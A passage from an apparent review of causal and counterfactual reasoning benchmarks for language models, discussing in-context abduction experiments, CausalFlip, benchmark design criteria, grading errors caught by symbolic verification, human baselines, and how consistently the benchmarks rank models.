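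Neither point shows that a network trained to predict sequences can perform abduction. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, tested whether one can by training small networks from scratch on invented data. Their task resembles the tutoring problem, in which a student's gain is 3 points per hour of tutoring plus a hidden personal factor. In tutoring terms, the network is given the hours and gains of several students, a marker for one of them, and a new number of hours for that student. It is not given the number of points each hour adds (β below), which changes from one sequence to the next.

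For the student who had two hours and gained 11 points, the answer for four hours is

y_new = y + β(x_new − x) = 11 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 17

The network therefore has to estimate β from the whole group and apply it to the marked student's own result. The 11 already includes the hidden factor, 5, so the network never has to calculate it separately. Miller and colleagues prove that such a shortcut exists whenever the causal rule and the observation together determine the hidden factor exactly.

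A 12-layer network with the same design as GPT-2 came close to the smallest possible error once its input contained enough examples. Three kinds of recurrent network, an older design, also learned the task but needed more examples. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a network copy information from earlier in its input, did no better than always predicting the average. Extra layers helped, even with the total number of attention heads fixed at eight, and so did more varied training data.

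This shows that a network can learn to carry a hidden factor over from an observed case to an imagined one without changing its weights at test time, but not that GPT-5.5 or Claude does so. The small networks were trained only on this task, and every training sequence ended with the true counterfactual answer. Ordinary text can't supply such answers for real people, because nobody knows what the same student would have gained with more tutoring. Computer code and arithmetic are exceptions, since anyone can rerun a program with a different input.

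### Similar questions with opposite answers

A model that relies on word cues should fail when similar wording calls for a different answer. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, built pairs of questions on this principle. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

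Other pairs reverse the pattern. Typing practice does improve typing speed during "city budget week", but city budget week doesn't increase both practice and speed. A model therefore can't get the answer from the form of the question alone.

The test relies on fine-tuning to detect whether a model has learned a shortcut. The model trains on one question from each pair and then has to answer the other, which it will get wrong if it has only learned which answer goes with umbrellas and traffic. The study tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three sets of 1,000 questions.

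| | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |

Wang, Zhu and Li take the low scores in the second row as a sign that the model relied on similar wording. But a model that always copied the answer from the matching question would score 0%, and these scores are all above 50%. They look more like the scores of a model that learned very little from the answers. The trap can't have affected the scores in the first row, because that model never saw the matching questions.

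The idea would be easy to adapt to prompting alone. A tester could put one question and its answer into the prompt as a solved example, then ask the other question. If accuracy were lower than with an unrelated example, the model would be copying from similar wording. The questions would also need changing, because they ask about causes in general, not about how a past event might have gone differently.

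### Criteria for a good test

*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) examined 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that models could solve many of them by recalling knowledge. Suppose a model is asked what will happen if you leave your umbrella at home and it rains in the afternoon. It has seen many stories about rain and umbrellas, so it can answer without working anything out. People also draw on memory, but the review argues that they could answer a fictional version of the question equally well.

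Some datasets also have bad gold answers. In one example, a woman sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he calls to comfort her. The gold answer for why the message led to the call is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions.

The review proposes four criteria for benchmarks, which it describes as desirable but not all necessary. A benchmark should ask about interventions or counterfactuals instead of correlations, allow open-ended answers, let testers add factors to make questions harder, and use fictional or uninformative content so that a model can't recall the answer. The table roughly assesses six tests against the last three criteria. It omits the first because all six tests at least use counterfactual wording.

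| Test | Open-ended answers | Adjustable number of factors | Answers hard to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | no, multiple choice | no | no |
| IfQA | partly, a word or two | no | no |
| CLadder | no, yes/no | partly | yes, with nonsense names |
| CounterBench | no, yes/no | yes, five to nine events | yes |
| Programs with a hidden number | yes, any number | yes | yes |
| WhatIfBench | yes, full explanations | no | partly |

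The programs meet the four criteria best, and they are also the only test here that requires abduction. That is a coincidence, because none of the criteria requires it. A benchmark could meet all four while stating every relevant fact in the prompt.

Invented words stop a model from recalling facts, but not from learning patterns in the wording. In 2024 the review called CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark available, but its nonsense names did not prevent the shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues later found. A test that generates new questions from the same templates would have the same weakness.

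### Correct answers marked wrong

Low scores can come from ambiguous wording, as with "causes" in CounterBench, or from lack of practice, as with sums in base 9. They can also come from the grading. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked four small models to write the probability formula that each CLadder question calls for. Graders usually check whether the text of such an answer matches the gold answer, but two different formulas can be equivalent. For instance, if smoking and infant mortality have no common cause, P(mortality | smoking) equals P(mortality | do(smoking)), so either formula is correct.

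Their program, DoVerifier, starts from the model's formula and applies every rewriting rule that the causal graph allows. It then does the same to each result, for up to 20 steps, and accepts the answer if it reaches the gold formula. The rules come from probability theory and Pearl's do-calculus, which specifies when we can drop an observation or an intervention, or exchange one for the other, without changing the formula's value. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the two formulas were equivalent.

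| Model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 80% | 58% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |

Mistral-7B's score rose by 36 points, while the two instruction-tuned models gained only 2 to 4. Most of the recovered answers used an intervention where the gold formula used an observation.

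GPT-4o often rejected correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 88% of answers matched the gold formula exactly, but GPT-4o accepted only 66% of all answers, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the exact matches. WhatIfBench also uses a language model as judge, though a much newer one.

Published CLadder scores are based on a final "yes" or "no", which a program can grade without comparing formulas, so these results don't mean that those scores are too low. DoVerifier's notation covers interventions but not counterfactuals, so nobody has yet measured how many correct counterfactual formulas text matching would reject.

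A question can also have several correct answers that are not equivalent. Suppose we want to estimate the effect of exercise on blood pressure from medical records. Income affects blood pressure through diet and exercise through gym membership. To remove the distortion from income, we could compare people with the same income, people with the same membership status, or people who match on both. All three methods are correct, but a benchmark may list only one.

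Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) studied 126 questions of this type in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*. Their program, CALVER, checks several answers from the same model against the causal graph and picks the one that passes the most checks. In a subset they audited, CALVER picked 21 valid answers. Comparing these with the answers listed in the benchmark would have marked 11 of them wrong.

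Having multiple correct answers also makes voting less reliable. Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, split equally among four answers, so each gets 15% of the votes. A single wrong answer with the other 40% then wins, and adding more votes makes that outcome more certain. Across the study's eight models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, voting produced a valid answer about 30% of the time, and CALVER did so 42.1% of the time. Most answers were wrong even with CALVER, so grading and voting explain only part of the low scores.

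Everyday questions have this problem too. In IfQA, 11.2% of the questions have more than one accepted answer, according to Yu and colleagues. The question writers could add alternative answers, but they may not have thought of every reasonable one. The six leading models tested in 2026 missed only 7% to 10% of the questions, so a modest number of missing alternatives could account for much of the remaining error.

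### What people score

A model's low score is more informative if people do much better on the same questions. Several of the tests have human scores, but the people tested range from specialists to ordinary students.

| Test | People tested | Human score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterBench | 2 doctoral students in causal inference | 97.75% | 91.8% (DeepSeek-V3 with the CoIn prompt, 2025) |
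| CLadder | 3 trained graduate students | 94.8% | over 90% (several reasoning models, 2026) |
| METER, counterfactual questions | 5 students | 91.0% | 77.5% (Gemini 3 Pro with solved examples, 2026) |
| Findings on real policies | 3 people | 63% to 65% | 96.3% (GPT-5.2, 2026) |
| Scrambled alphabet, steps of two letters | participants in an earlier study | 51.5% | 97.3% (GPT-5.4, 2026) |
| IfQA | none | none | 93.0% (Qwen3-Max, 2026) |
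| WhatIfBench | none | none | 64.6 out of 100 (GPT-5.5, 2026) |

METER provides the clearest evidence of a real weakness, because students without special training in causal inference beat the best model by more than 13 points. CounterBench and CLadder compare models with trained specialists, and most adults would probably score lower than they did. The CLadder figure comes from only 100 questions, so it could easily be off by four points, which would bring the best reasoning models close to the graduate students' score.

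Some formal tasks may be too hard for people. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues discuss the Corr2Cause benchmark, which asks for the causal relationships among lettered variables, given only a list of which ones are statistically independent. They suggest that people who don't know the relevant algorithm would fail too, even with a handful of variables. A model's failure on such a task would be weak evidence that it can't reason about causes in the ordinary sense.

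People wrote and checked questions and graded answers for IfQA and WhatIfBench, but they didn't take the tests. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5's 64.6 on WhatIfBench is poor, especially since the model didn't see the marking guide.

### Why the rankings disagree

If several tests measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of six models on WhatIfBench, CounterBench and IfQA with their ranking on a general index of model ability. The rank correlations were 0.94, 0.37 and 0.09, respectively. With six models and no ties, the formula is

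ρ = 1 − Σd² / 35

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The three correlations are compatible with only one order of the models on the general index, which the table includes.

| Model | General index (inferred) | WhatIfBench | CounterBench | IfQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 (64.62) | 2 (83.57%) | 2 (92.57%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 2 (59.11) | 4 (79.97%) | 3 (91.86%) |
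| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 3 (56.33) | 5 (78.33%) | 5 (90.00%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 | 4 (55.12) | 1 (85.71%) | 4 (90.43%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 5 | 6 (51.99) | 3 (80.00%) | 6 (89.71%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 6 | 5 (52.26) | 6 (76.74%) | 1 (93.00%) |

The tests also give inconsistent results. The correlation is 0.37 between WhatIfBench and IfQA, 0.20 between WhatIfBench and CounterBench, and −0.26 between CounterBench and IfQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three benchmarks measure complementary abilities.

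That may be true, but six models are too few to show it. Even if a test were unrelated to general ability, a correlation of 0.37 or higher would appear about a quarter of the time. The low figure for IfQA comes almost entirely from Qwen3-Max, which is first on IfQA and last on the index. The correlation for the other five models is 0.90.

Close scores make the ranks even less stable. The six models' scores span only 3.3 points on IfQA and 9.0 on CounterBench, compared with 12.6 on WhatIfBench. On CounterBench, GLM-5.1 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.03 points, less than one question out of 1,200. If those two swapped ranks, the correlation with the general index would rise from 0.37 to 0.54.

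The 0.94 for WhatIfBench is harder to attribute to chance, since only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree with the index that closely. But agreement with a general index isn't evidence that a test measures counterfactual reasoning. WhatIfBench may simply reward thorough, well-organized explanations, which stronger models write on any subject. To find out, researchers could ask the same models to explain what did happen after smartphones spread, grade the answers the same way, and see whether the ranking or the scores change. METER's questions about stated causes already provide this kind of control.
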